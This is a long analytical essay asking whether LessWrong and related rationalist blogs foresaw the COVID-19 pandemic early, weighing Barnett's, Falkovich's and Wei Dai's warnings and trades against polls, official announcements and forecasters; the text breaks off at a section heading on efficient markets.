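# Did LessWrong see COVID-19 coming, and does it matter for AI forecasts?

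## The claim, and what was publicly known in early 2020

The rationalist community is a loose network of writers and readers around the forum LessWrong, the blog Slate Star Codex (later Astral Codex Ten) and related sites. They share an interest in probability, cognitive bias and the risks of artificial intelligence. Many of them believe the community recognised the COVID-19 pandemic before health officials, journalists and investors did. Some also see this as a reason to trust the community's unusual forecasts on other subjects, especially AI.

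The blogger Jacob Falkovich stated the claim in its usual form in *The Path to Reason* (October 2020). He wrote that rationalists had never paid special attention to medicine, yet got basically everything about the virus right "months ahead of the majority of government officials, journalists, and supposed experts". By his own account, rationalists raised the alarm in private in January and were publishing posts on buying masks and preparing for quarantine by late February. The US government declared a national emergency on 13 March, about two weeks after those posts. A lead of months therefore fits only the private conversations, which outsiders can hardly check, or particular advice such as mask-wearing, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) discouraged throughout March.

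LessWrong exists to cultivate good judgement, so its members have more at stake in such an episode than most online communities would. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the forum in March 2009 out of his posts on Overcoming Bias, a group blog he wrote with the economist Robin Hanson. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes LessWrong's purpose as improving both epistemic rationality (believing what is true) and instrumental rationality (achieving one's aims). But people who meet online see one another's opinions and seldom their decisions. Many of the opinions that set rationalists apart, such as those on quantum mechanics or on freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, will not be settled soon, whereas their opinions on the pandemic could be checked within weeks.

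### Two theories about disagreeing with the consensus

Yudkowsky set out the reasoning behind the track-record argument in 2009, in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*. He guesses that someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy, because some people are generally more willing to hold views that most reject. But a person can also arrive at an unpopular view by investigating carefully and judging correctly which experts to distrust, and those habits should carry over to other questions. So there should be a smaller group of contrarians whose unpopular views tend to be true.

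Yudkowsky proposed finding it by polling ten thousand educated people on a long list of disputed claims and looking for clusters in the answers. He would use a few disputes he considered settled as reference points. In his view, atheism and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics are correct, and the idea of philosophical zombies (beings physically identical to humans but without consciousness) is a mistake. If the people who got these right also leaned towards cold fusion, he would reconsider it.

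He attached serious qualifications. As far as he knew, nobody had run such a poll. He thought the anchors were abstract and had more in common with one another than with, say, dietary science, and that adding practical ones would raise the risk of including a false one. He also ranked the method below studying the actual arguments, writing that "meta should be spice, not meat". On this theory, COVID-19 looks like an excellent anchor because it was practical and beyond dispute by April 2020, but it qualifies only if the alarmed view was contrarian when rationalists adopted it.

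Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a background in medicine, defends nearly the opposite policy. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) argues that one's own conviction should weigh no more than that of any other equally competent judge, and that the balance of opinion among peers and superiors should dominate. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure, and that they are equally good judges who have shared all their evidence. An outsider would do best to split the difference at 60%, and so would they, because neither has grounds for thinking that the other is more likely to be wrong. Larger groups do better still. If errors are independent and centred on the truth, the average of 100 guesses has about a tenth of the expected error of a single guess. In practice, Lewis recommends finding the plausible class of experts, adopting their view where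 they agree, and having little confidence in any view where they do not.

Experts do fail, but Lewis answers that objection by asking, "How are you better?" Experts with a poor forecasting record are no worse on that count than an outsider with no record in the field, and they still know more about it. He also warns that success stories can mislead, giving the example of a mother who plans to take up day trading and has heard of the amateurs who got rich but not of the others who lost their money. He suggests that someone who really has seen something new test it by publishing it and seeing whether experts change their views.

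Lewis accepts that an outsider can be right, and he would count a good record in the relevant field in their favor. He disagrees with the contrarian theory about how much one success should raise anyone's standing. For COVID-19, that depends on whether there was an expert consensus to beat.

### Four things "early" can mean

The claim that someone was early on COVID-19 may mean that they gave a pandemic a higher probability than others did. To check this, we need a dated probability from that person, or at least an unambiguous statement, and someone else's estimate of the same event.

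Saying that someone saw COVID-19 coming may also mean that the person acted sooner than others on the same probability. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, defends this reading in his April 2020 essay *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*. He had once surveyed a forum on probabilistic reasoning about cryonics, the freezing of brains for later revival. Frequent users, many of whom had paid for the procedure, gave it a 12% chance of working, while a control group with no interest in it gave 15%. Those who paid thought a 12% chance was worth the price. Alexander thinks the clever amateurs of early 2020 likewise decided that the chance of a pandemic was high enough to act on, without necessarily rating it higher than epidemiologists did.

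A precaution is worth taking when *p* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of disaster, *L* is the loss the precaution would avert and *C* is the expense and other harm it causes. At a 3% probability, a store of food is worth buying if it averts a loss more than 33 times its price; at 30%, a little over three times is enough. Cheap precautions are therefore worth taking across a wide range of probabilities, so stocking up on food in February is poor evidence of how likely someone thought disaster was. Officials face a higher *C* because a public alarm can itself cause panic and disruption, which makes acting before they did less impressive.

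People can also privately believe that a danger is coming without warning others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2020), in *On “armchair epidemiology”*, apologised to a friend for having been too afraid of ridicule to warn her adequately. Public warnings also need to be judged over more than one outbreak. Alexander praises the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called preparation a civic duty in February 2020, but notes that she had sounded the same alarm over Ebola in 2014, citing a CDC projection of a million cases when there turned out to be about 30,000. Alexander does not fault her for this, since preparing was sensible both times and the alarm may have helped to contain Ebola. But because she raised the alarm both times, her 2020 warning is not evidence that she can tell which outbreaks will spread.

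The most demanding sense of "early" is a correct forecast of how many cases or deaths there would be, and by when. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote on 6 February that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic" but that such a pandemic was still possible, and she later published an article urging readers to stock up on supplies. Her forecast of scale was wrong, but her public warning was early and her advice was good.

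### The public calendar

Anyone's claim to have been early has to stand against what a newspaper reader in North America could already know.

| Date (2020) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–26 January | Morning Consult poll: 37% of Americans are very concerned about the virus spreading in the US |
| 27–28 January | Ipsos poll: 49% of Canadians see a threat to the world, 30% to Canada, 16% to themselves and their families |
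| 30 January | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international public health emergency |
| 31 January | The US declares a public health emergency and restricts travel from China |
| 2 February | The New York Times reports that many leading experts think a pandemic likely |
| 12 February | The Dow Jones Industrial Average reaches its record high |
| 19 February | The S&P 500 reaches its record high |
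| 21–27 February | Italy locks down its first towns |
| 25 February | The CDC warns Americans that "disruption to everyday life may be severe"; San Francisco declares an emergency |
| 26 February | Canada's health minister advises people to stock up on food and medication |
| 8–10 March | Italy extends its lockdown to the whole country |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |
| 12–13 March | Ohio and then fifteen more states close their schools; the US declares a national emergency |

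Worry about the virus was common in January, which roughly limits how strongly it can indicate good judgement. Suppose that everyone with unusually good judgement was very concerned in late January, along with 37% of everybody else. Learning that a person was very concerned would then multiply the odds that they have good judgement by 1/0.37, or about 2.7. A view held by one person in a hundred could multiply the odds by up to a hundred. The poll overstates how many people had understood the danger, since respondents also reported high concern about Ebola and Zika, though not nearly as high. People could also be very concerned without expecting a lockdown.

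By 2 February, the expert view was also prominent in the news. The New York Times quoted Thomas Frieden, a former director of the CDC, who thought it "increasingly unlikely that the virus can be contained". Anyone who wrote on a forum at the end of that month that a pandemic was likely was agreeing with what he had said four weeks earlier. Such a post would be contrarian only if it added something, such as a number or advice that officials were not yet giving.

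Accounts of the market's peak differ because they rely on different indices. Alexander dates the all-time high to 12 February, which is right for the Dow, but the broader S&P 500 peaked a week later. The difference matters for dating any bet against the market, including Wei Dai's. Alexander also puts the real plunge in mid-March, but the S&P 500 had already lost 11% by 28 February, according to the columnist John Rekenthaler in Morningstar's *Almost nobody knew*. Some friends of Rekenthaler's insisted that by mid-February any informed observer could see lockdowns coming. He attributed this to hindsight bias, arguing that if many people had known, they would have sold. His friends objected that by this standard no evidence of foresight could ever count, since he would always answer with the share price. They had a point about his method, but the timing of public warnings gives little support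 to their claim about mid-February. Experts were publicly predicting a pandemic in early February, but official warnings that ordinary life in America might be severely disrupted came only in the last week of the month.

### Forecasters, newspapers and epidemiologists

Institutions disagreed, so outsiders had no single view to follow or defy. On 20 February, superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had identified as consistently accurate on short-range questions, gave a 3% chance that the WHO would report more than 200,000 cases a month later. Two weeks later they saw no reason to revise that forecast, according to *New blog*, a notice from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies risk communication. The official count reached 125,288 on 12 March. The next day, they still gave an 86% chance to a total between 100,000 and 200,000 and only 13%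 to anything higher, according to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020). The count passed 200,000 by 19 March.

One miss at 3% does not discredit a forecaster, because events with a 3% chance sometimes happen. The question was also about reported cases, which depend on testing, so the 3% was not an estimate of the chance of a pandemic. It is still a useful benchmark for other forecasts. If someone had written down 20% for the same question on the same day, the outcome would favour their forecast over the superforecasters' by nearly seven to one.

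The question writers also had trouble imagining the scale. On 21 February the project's public site, Good Judgment Open, opened a question on worldwide deaths by 1 June, *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020). It closed eleven weeks early, on 15 March, because deaths had already passed 5,500, which made the answer "More than 5,500" certain.

Press coverage was mixed. Alexander collects embarrassing examples: a Vox tweet answering "No" to whether this would be a deadly pandemic, a Daily Beast piece calling flu the real threat, and a New York Times article headed "The pandemic panic". But the New York Times also ran the 2 February report, and Piper was writing for Vox. Rationalists can therefore look prescient or late depending on which article they are compared with.

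Some epidemiologists were alarmed well before the public shutdowns. Imperial College London estimated on 25 January that each case had infected 2.6 others on average, so controlling the virus would require blocking well over 60% of transmission. In mid-February the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told the Wall Street Journal that a pandemic was likely and that 40% to 70% of the world's people might then catch the virus within a year. Daily Kos' *There are officially 67 000 cases of COVID 19* repeated his remark at the time.

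Their colleagues were less sure. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) is the best record of specialist opinion. It reports thirteen weekly surveys of infectious-disease modellers from 18 February to 11 May 2020. Forty-one people took part, about nineteen in a typical week, and McAndrew and Reich averaged their probabilities with equal weights. In the first survey, they asked whether the WHO's count of confirmed US cases on 1 April would exceed 100, a question recorded in McAndrew's *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19*. Just over 60% of respondents thought it would, Reich told a reporter for *Here's How More Than 20 Infectious-Disease Experts See Coronavirus Playing Out*. By the time This Song Is So Sick carried that article in March, the count was 11,274. The first survey took place in the same week that the superforecasters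 settled on their 3% forecast.

In the first four weekly surveys, the group's median case forecast for the coming Sunday was also too low, by 51% on average. In the first five, the typical modeller scored worse than a hypothetical forecaster who spread probability evenly over the range of the group's answers. Scarce testing contributed to the errors. In March and April the modellers estimated that tests had detected between 6% and 16% of American infections, but some later estimates were as low as 0.1%. From the fifth survey on, with weekly feedback and better data, the average error fell to 2.5%. The combined 90% intervals contained the true count all thirteen times, but only because they were very wide.

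The modellers did better on the eventual death toll. In mid-March, when the US had recorded fewer than 100 deaths, they gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The actual toll was 336,802. A computational model that the federal government was using in late March predicted 81,000.

Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID 19* quotes Tetlock as later saying that the specialists "were really good at warning us about the fundamental danger" but perhaps less adept at keeping up with the crisis as it moved. The public's forecasts were worse than the experts'. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople in April 2020 how many people in the UK would die of the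 disease by the end of the year. The experts' median answer was 30,000 and the laypeople's 20,000; the official count reached 75,346. Respondents also gave a range that they were 75% sure would contain the answer. It did so for 36% of the experts and 10% of the laypeople. Even among the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test, the figure was only 16%.

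## The warnings on LessWrong and related blogs

### Matthew Barnett's 2%

The community's first prominent public warning came on 26 January 2020, when Matthew Barnett posted *Concerning the Recent 2019-Novel Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020) on the EA Forum. He gave the outbreak a better than 2% chance of killing more than 50 million people within a year, and he expected this to sound alarmist. There were 2,808 confirmed cases at the time, and the WHO declared an emergency four days later.

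Barnett had spent several hours that day reading about the virus. He compared it with a list of features that scientists expect in a pandemic that could cause a global disaster. It seemed to spread before symptoms appeared, it infected people easily, few people were immune, no treatment existed, and it killed a small but significant share of patients. SARS, Ebola and the 2009 swine flu fitted that profile less well, so he was not much reassured that the world had got through them. He also fitted an exponential curve to the reported cases, *N* = 38.7 × e^(0.389 × (*t* + 11)), where *t* is the number of days since 26 January. On that curve, cases double every 1.8 days. Extended to 15 February, it gives 6.7 million cases, when the official count was about 67,000. Barnett did not extend it that far, but the gap shows that a few days of early counts are a poor guide to the following month.

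Barnett's weakest figure was the death rate. He cited a news report that put it above 3% and an expert's estimate that 100,000 people already had the virus. A commenter pointed out that these figures conflicted. If there were 35 times as many infections as confirmed cases, and hospitals were not missing deaths, the true death rate would be about a thirty-fifth of the reported one. Barnett replied that many of the infected had not yet had time to die. Both effects were real, and nearly two years later he wrote that he had not known which was larger. The missed cases turned out to matter more, and he put the share of infected people who died at under 1%.

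The 50 million deaths in Barnett's threshold did not happen, and the toll in 2020 was about a tenth of that number. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimate in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* that there were 4.47 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected without the pandemic) in 2020 and 10.36 million in 2021. A later analysis, *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, puts the 2020 figure higher, at 5.89 million.

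That hardly counts against him, because a forecast of 2% also gives a 98% chance that the event will not happen. If a sceptic had said 0.1%, the outcome would favour the sceptic by only 0.999 to 0.98, which is almost no evidence. For the same reason, the pandemic that did occur cannot prove that 2% was the right number. The warning was sound because the evidence supported roughly that probability and the response he proposed was modest. A 2% chance of 50 million deaths is a million deaths in expectation, and Barnett was asking people to read about preparation, limit their exposure and alert those most at risk.

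Barnett's number was not unusual among forecasters either. A commenter pointed out that Metaculus, a public site that pools its users' predictions, showed roughly the same odds of a catastrophe on that scale. Barnett credited two friends with persuading him that the general silence did not reflect any model of the outbreak, and his own contribution was to say it publicly.

About a month later, as share prices fell, he put the chance of 50 million deaths at 15% to 20%, then cut it to about 5% after more research. He also calculated that a death rate of 2% to 3% could mean 60 to 160 million deaths. You get roughly that range if 40% to 70% of humanity catches the virus, as Lipsitch had suggested, and the death rate among confirmed cases applies to everyone infected.

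Readers of Barnett's January post disagreed widely. One offered an even-odds bet that confirmed deaths would stay below 10,000 in 2020. Someone accepted on 30 January, and within about a week the reader who had offered the bet thought they would probably lose. Countries reported about 1.8 million deaths that year. Another reader estimated that the average person had a one in 67 risk of dying from the virus, which implies an expected death toll of some 116 million. A third reader bet £500 against £50 that this estimate was at least ten times too high, and estimates of excess deaths indicate that he was right by a wide margin. Someone who now remembers only Barnett's post misses how widely the forecasts varied.

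The same caution applies to a recollection of a forecasting tournament that some rationalists held in mid-January, in which one participant gave better than even odds of 10,000 deaths. That would have been an impressive forecast so early, but the only record is a memory of one entry, and people will remember the boldest entry that came true in any tournament.

### Falkovich and the smoke-filled room

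The best-known warning came a month after Barnett's. Falkovich (2020), in *Seeing the Smoke*, asked why so few people were preparing for a pandemic that was already in the news. He answered with an experiment from the 1960s. Someone alone in a room that begins to fill with smoke will soon leave. If two other people in the room ignore the smoke, almost everyone stays, looking nervously at the others for as long as 20 minutes.

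Falkovich thought people were treating the virus in the same way. In his view, they could see the danger but were waiting for someone else to act because they feared looking foolish more than falling ill. He gave his readers permission to prepare, and advised them to buy food, water, soap and medicine and to decide in advance what would make them stay at home. A month's supply of dry food and disinfectant wipes cost about $100.

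He also blamed poor intuition about exponential growth. He wrote that cases outside China were doubling every five days and that the disease was 20 times as deadly as seasonal flu. A reader of his blog objected to the fatality comparison, citing the cruise ship Diamond Princess, where 6 of 706 infected people had died, or 0.85%. Falkovich answered that this still made the virus 8.5 times as deadly as flu, and his advice did not depend on the exact rate.

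Falkovich's own preparations were modest. On 17 February, Yudkowsky had asked on Twitter how markets should react to an obvious looming pandemic. Falkovich had not made an active trade in ten years, but after some hesitation he sold 10% of his shares and began buying respirators and beans. He stocked up on a month of necessities and put off booking flights for April. The S&P 500 peaked on 19 February, so he probably sold within days of the peak.

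Falkovich wrote his essay after making his trade. He dated one passage 26 February, published the essay on his blog on the 27th, and cross-posted it to LessWrong on the 28th. By then the CDC had told Americans to expect severe disruption and Canada's health minister had advised people to stock up, so North Americans waiting for permission to prepare already had it from officials. Falkovich nevertheless wrote as though rationalists were almost alone in taking the threat seriously, and called COVID-19 "the best exam for Rationalists" since Bitcoin. He said he was submitting his answer to be tested by events instead of waiting two months to see what happened.

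He deserves credit for putting this in writing before the American outbreak was obvious. But he gave no probability of a pandemic and no estimate of its size, so his warning is hard to check. Spencer Greenberg (2020), writing on the site Clearer Thinking, reported the Metaculus odds for 25 February, which are easier to check. They were 50% for at least 6.3 million infections by the end of the year, 25% for at least 60 million and 9% for at least a billion. Confirmed cases alone passed 60 million before the year ended, so Metaculus forecasters had given about a one in four chance to an outcome at least as bad as what happened.

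The essay persuaded readers. Sammy Martin, in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020), thanked Falkovich for making him fully aware of the danger on 27 February. (X-risks, or existential risks, threaten humanity's survival or future.) A reader in Australia had assumed there was no need to worry while markets were calm, and began stocking up only after reading the post. The LessWrong moderator who selected it for wider attention concluded from it that people had social permission to worry. These reactions support Falkovich's account of conformity, but they fit badly with his view that rationality teaches people to escape it, because many of his fellow rationalists had also been waiting for someone they trusted to act first.

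### Was the forum ahead?

In early April 2020, a LessWrong member counted the forum's posts about the virus to see whether it had given good early warning. The count was six up to 20 February, the member's date for the start of the market crash, and included three posts that the member had missed and another reader pointed out. One of the six was Barnett's, published on the EA Forum. The others were a thread for "preppers", notes on washing hands, a question about lasting disability, an appeal for help with Metaculus forecasts and a post on making sense of the statistics. Posts then appeared at about one a day until 27 February, when the rate jumped to four or five a day. By that measure, the forum lagged the stock market by about a week.

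Other members criticised the measure. One argued that if somebody had posted a perfect survival guide on 11 February, the graph would have looked much the same, because most people would still have started writing only when the crisis reached them. This is right, so the content of the early posts matters more than their number. The forum does not do much better on content. A sceptic counted only Barnett's post as an alarm, since the others discussed the virus without arguing that it was likely to spread widely. A defender replied that the question about disability had been a reason to take the disease seriously, and that hardly anyone on LessWrong had argued against preparing.

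The lag also depends on when the crash began. Another member dated the crash to 24 February, because closing prices on the 20th and 21st were about where they had been for two weeks. That date shortens the lag to three days. Prices kept falling well into March, so a reader who acted on the late-February posts could still have avoided losses, though anyone who backed out during a rebound of more than 5% at the end of February would have lost out.

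Several people said the real response had happened in private. One had prepared early and scared a friend into preparing too, but posted nothing, thinking that others had the same information. Members of shared houses were passing round draft plans. An organiser in Berlin used preparing for the virus as an example of applied rationality at a meetup on 16 February. The member who had counted the posts was unconvinced, and asked why people who were busy preparing in private would all have found time to write after the same date.

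The stories of private foresight are plausible, but people who had dismissed the virus had much less reason to join the discussion and say so. Aaronson was unusual in admitting that he had told a friend on 4 February that ordinary flu was the greater risk. Without a survey from the time, nobody can say how many rationalists were quietly stocking up and how many agreed with him.

The member who counted the posts later reviewed Falkovich's essay for LessWrong's retrospective on the writing of 2020. This time the member compared the essay with the New York Times, searching the newspaper's archive by date for articles containing "COVID" or "coronavirus".

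| Dates in February 2020 | Articles found | Articles per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 85 | 12 |
| 8–15 | 85 | 11 |
| 16–22 | 65 | 9 |
| 23–27 | 108 | 22 |

These counts are rough because the archive's date filter was unreliable, but the newspaper's coverage surged in the same week as the forum's. By the time Falkovich published, the Times had run an opinion piece calling containment hopeless and was reporting that school closures might follow. The reviewer concluded that Falkovich's essay was about as timely as the paper's coverage.

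The review also contains the best defence of an attentive outsider. Of the 85 articles in the first week of February, the reviewer thought only two were crucial in retrospect: the report that experts expected a pandemic, and one on whether people without symptoms could spread the virus. Readers had to find these among stories of quarantined cruise passengers and first local cases. Anyone who picked them out and acted on them showed some judgement, even though the information was public. The reviewer credited Falkovich with this kind of judgement for selling shares, but wrongly dated the market's peak to 9 February, which makes his sale look later relative to the peak than it was.

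A writer on the EA Forum gave a harsher assessment years later. After reading LessWrong's COVID-19 posts in chronological order and comparing them with opinion polls, official announcements and reports of panic buying, the writer concluded that the community's reputation for foresight was "a complete myth". The evidence included a discussion on 25 February about when the Center for Applied Rationality, a Bay Area organisation that teaches the community's methods, should cancel its workshops. The top answer followed CDC guidance and recommended cancelling once officials had confirmed spread in the US and begun to announce measures such as school closures. San Francisco declared an emergency the same day, three days before Falkovich published LessWrong's most prominent call to prepare.

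The comparison with shoppers is weaker. News reports from 29 February to 3 March, just after Falkovich's post, describe stripped shelves at Costco stores in Oregon and Ontario and similar scenes in Seattle. Some shops in New York and elsewhere had sold out of masks in January, but that shows only that some people were worried then, as some rationalists were.

One reply accused the critic of picking only the data points that supported the critic's conclusion. A single alarmed New York Times article, for instance, is weak evidence about a month in which many other reports were calm. The respondent thought rationalists had been slower than officials, and perhaps the public, in Taiwan, but saw no good case that they had been slower than officials or the public in the US and Europe. The respondent found the polls the strongest part of the critic's evidence. The critic then narrowed the claim,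 saying that the forum may have been a few days behind, or a week at most, and that nobody had shown it was ahead. This narrower claim is hard to dispute for the forum's public posts. Nobody polled LessWrong members, so the polls do not settle what they privately believed.

How early LessWrong's warnings were depends on whom they are compared with. A hospital worker in Australia reported that LessWrong was two or three days ahead of the hospital's managers, who were still telling staff to calm people down while forum users were advising people to stock up. That lead is useful, but LessWrong could still have been a few days behind the CDC.

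A computer scientist made another comparison in April 2020, after reading Ross Douthat's claim in the New York Times that alarmists on anonymous Twitter were a better guide than public health officials until mid-March. He went through tweets from 1 January to 14 February by an Imperial College research institute and by Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's former co-blogger. Before 20 January the institute was posting about the outbreak but Hanson was not. In early February Hanson correctly concluded that the virus would spread widely, but up to the 13th readers could have got everything he offered from the experts. On the 14th he made a distinctive proposal, that authorities deliberately infect paid volunteers under controlled conditions. Douthat tweeted nothing about the virus in those six weeks.

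This test compares just one contrarian with one very active group of experts. It also compares what people knew, whereas much of the rationalists' case rests on what they advised. Still, it is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the experts were silent in January.

### Dominic Cummings and Downing Street

Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser in early 2020, later credited rationalist bloggers, including Falkovich and Scott Alexander, with helping to convince people in Downing Street that Britain had to change its coronavirus policy. If he is right, the posts may have mattered far more than their dates suggest. His account also implies that some people at the centre of a major government did not yet find the case for alarm obvious.

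The critic on the EA Forum doubted Cummings's account and his credibility, citing his later attacks on public health officials and the scandal over his own conduct during lockdown. The timing gives some reason for doubt. On 14 March, 15 days after Falkovich's post reached LessWrong, 229 scientists were still publicly urging the British government to bring in stronger measures. The government advised against non-essential contact on 16 March and announced a lockdown on 23 March. The blog posts may have changed Cummings's mind without changing policy for some time, or he may have given the bloggers credit that belonged partly to the scientists.

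Another commenter accepted that rationalist blogs had influenced Cummings but questioned what this proved. Cummings read those blogs, which gave the bloggers a chance to persuade him, while members of a prepper forum had no such chance. The commenter compared this to Kim Kardashian once persuading Donald Trump to free a prisoner, which nobody takes as evidence that she is a leading thinker on criminal justice. The analogy supports the point that influencing Cummings doesn't show the bloggers were first to see the danger. It is less convincing as a judgement of their usefulness, because explaining a danger clearly to someone powerful is valuable even when the explanation contains nothing new.

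### Gregory Lewis's criticism

Lewis, who had argued before the pandemic for deferring to experts, spoke on the 80,000 Hours podcast in mid-April 2020 about how effective altruists, a group that overlaps heavily with the rationalists, had responded to COVID-19. He began by saying that many of those he knew had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" compared with most people, and especially with most non-experts, in seeing that the disease could become a major global threat. He said they had also been good citizens in trying to raise the alarm.

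He was much less kind about the discussion that followed, which he called a "miasma of obnoxious stupidity". He knew other people with relevant expertise who found it so infuriating that they were thinking of leaving the community. He said amateurs were working out for themselves why early death rates mislead, which they could have learned from any epidemiology textbook. His examples were right censoring, where some patients' outcomes are still unknown, and imperfect ascertainment, where mild cases go uncounted. Barnett had been unable to weigh these two problems against each other in January.

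Lewis's sharpest complaint was about the many effective altruists who had condemned the British government for trying to slow the epidemic instead of suppressing it. Lewis had since read the papers of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, and judged that its members had identified what mattered weeks before the amateurs did. Some critics had suggested that the Chief Medical Officer, a former professor of public health, might not understand how cases go uncounted. Lewis allowed that the critics may have reached the right answer, but thought they had done so by chance. The open letter of 14 March complicates this, since its 229 signatories also thought the policy was wrong, although none was a leading expert on how diseases spread.

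Lewis also objected to confident advice on cloth masks. In a randomised trial, health workers given cloth masks had done worse than the control group. Lewis acknowledged that many of the control group had worn medical masks, so the trial could not show that cloth masks were harmful, but he thought anyone recommending them should at least have mentioned the trial. Some rationalists did consult research on masks, and they were ahead of the official advice. In late February Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, cited a meta-analysis of medical masks in which masks and hand hygiene together cut infections by 27%, against a statistically insignificant 14% for hand hygiene alone. Lewis leaned slightly towards medical masks for the public when the CDC had only just stopped discouraging them.

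## Wei Dai's bet and Zvi Mowshowitz's forecasts

LessWrong's public warnings came late, but one of its members had already bet on a crash. Around 10 February 2020, when the S&P 500 was at about 3,350, Wei Dai bought put options on the index with a strike price of 3,000 and an expiry date of 17 April. A put option gives the right to sell at a fixed price until a set date, so it gains value when the market falls. If the index had not fallen below 3,000 by 17 April, anyone still holding the options would have lost everything they had paid for them.

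Dai announced the trade about two weeks after he made it, in a LessWrong discussion, *Open & Welcome Thread* (2020), when someone asked how to bet on a fall with a few thousand dollars. Dai had just suggested that investors were taking false comfort from the 1918 flu, when share prices fell little. Wartime censors had played down that pandemic and kept people at work, he wrote, so prices could drop much further this time. By 25 February the S&P 500 had lost about 7.5% in eleven days, according to *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, and Dai's options were already in profit.

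He kept readers informed as the crash went on. Most of the dates below are approximate and rest on the events his comments mention.

| Date (2020) | Dai's position |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Buys the puts |
| Mid-February | Down 40% at one point, as the market keeps rising |
| About 24–26 February | Up 125%; he discloses the trade |
| End of February | Up 700%, then 1,000% |
| Soon after 6 March | Up 1,500%; a second put is up 2,300% |
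| 9–16 March | Up 2,600% and 5,200%, then back to 2,300% and 4,200% |
| About 25–26 March | Has sold some; sells a third of the rest well below their peak |
| After 17 April | Reports a final gain of about ten times his stake |

The second put had a lower strike price. Puts with lower strike prices cost less because the index must fall further before they pay off, so their prices can rise by a larger multiple in a crash.

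Dai lost about 80% of his paper profit. He had underestimated how quickly the US government and the Federal Reserve would support the economy, and thought he had paid too much attention to epidemiology and too little to economic policy. He had also exchanged many of his puts for later-dated ones, which became almost worthless when the market recovered. One reader who sold shares after seeing Dai's first comment and bought them back the following Monday made only about 3%.

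In a note added on 24 March, Dai wrote that on 8 February he had collected ideas for preventing or limiting the pandemic, and that he then sent them to several people who worked on preparedness. Those messages would be better evidence than the trade of what he believed about the virus, because the recipients could confirm what he wrote and when.

### What an eightfold gain implies

When his puts were up 700%, and so worth eight times what he had paid, Dai concluded that on 10 February the market had seen less than a 1 in 8 chance of things getting this bad. The reasoning is sound, and mathematicians know the rule behind it as Markov's inequality. Imagine a lottery ticket that costs $1 and can never be worth less than nothing. If it had more than a 1 in 8 chance of being worth $8, that chance alone would make it worth more than $1. An option works the same way, because its owner can always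 let it lapse. If its price is the average of its possible later values, weighted by their probabilities, then

P(the option becomes worth at least 8 times its price) ≤ 1/8.

The limit covers the chance of the puts reaching that value at any time before expiry, so it holds even if Dai picked a good day for his calculation. At their peak the puts were worth 27 times their cost, which makes the limit for that outcome 1 in 27. Investors also tend to overpay for protection against a crash, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, so they probably thought the chance was even lower.

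But, as with the superforecasters' 3%, a low probability is not necessarily wrong. The limit also applies to a crash in share prices, which a pandemic did not guarantee. To predict a crash, an investor had to expect that the virus would spread in the West and that much of the economy would then shut down. Someone who gave the spread a 60% chance, and a shutdown a 20% chance if it did spread, would have given both happening a 12% chance, slightly below Dai's limit. One commenter on the economics site Econlib had expected the virus to spread quickly but was surprised by the shutdowns.

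Dai acknowledged that he had been lucky. Options were unusually cheap when he bought them, apparently because traders had grown used to central banks rescuing the market, and he hadn't known this. Russia then refused to join Saudi Arabia in cutting oil production. He had not foreseen that the CDC would bungle its test kits, or that the Food and Drug Administration would hold up independent testing, which made containment in the US nearly impossible. He had also lived in China, and his father was born in Wuhan.

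These pieces of luck don't all count equally against Dai. The oil dispute had nothing to do with his reasoning. His ties to Wuhan may have helped him see the danger, as a reader pointed out, but he would still have been using real knowledge. The cheap options weaken the case for his foresight but strengthen his case against the market, because if crash insurance was too cheap, it was mispriced whatever happened with the virus.

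### How many people were betting?

Someone on Twitter objected that people hear about the bets that win. If 20 people without special insight each make an independent bet with a 1 in 8 chance of success, the chance that at least one wins is 1 − (7/8)^20, or about 93%. The average number of winners is 2.5.

How much a win should impress you therefore depends on how you heard about it. Suppose a person with real insight has an even chance of winning such a bet. If you picked one person in advance and they won, the odds that they have insight should quadruple (1/2 divided by 1/8). If you heard only that someone among the 20 had won, you learned almost nothing, because that was 93% likely by luck alone.

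People who bet on a crash in February 2020 would all win or lose together, so their bets were not independent. The 20 bets are better imagined as bets on different dangers over many years, such as Ebola, a debt crisis or a war. An Econlib reader said that at least one person rationalists credited with predicting this pandemic had also predicted the previous three, none of which spread in the same way.

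Dai accepted the objection and agreed that others should discount the trade. He had written that it settled the matter "at least for me". He knew about his bet before it paid off, so he did not need to worry that he had heard of it only because it won. But he would still have to count his other bets, including any that lost.

Dai's defenders could point to his similarly large returns on cryptocurrency and on the domain name weidai.com, which he bought when Chinese domain names were worth little and sold years later. One LessWrong member also recalled that in mid-February, before the crash, they thought of Dai's old investment advice and then talked to him about what to do. This is a good answer to the selection objection because the member picked Dai out before knowing the result, though it would be better if the member had written it down at the time. The earlier successes are weaker support,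 since the markets for cryptocurrency and domain names were young and small, and beating them may take different skills from beating the S&P 500.

### The dispute over efficient markets

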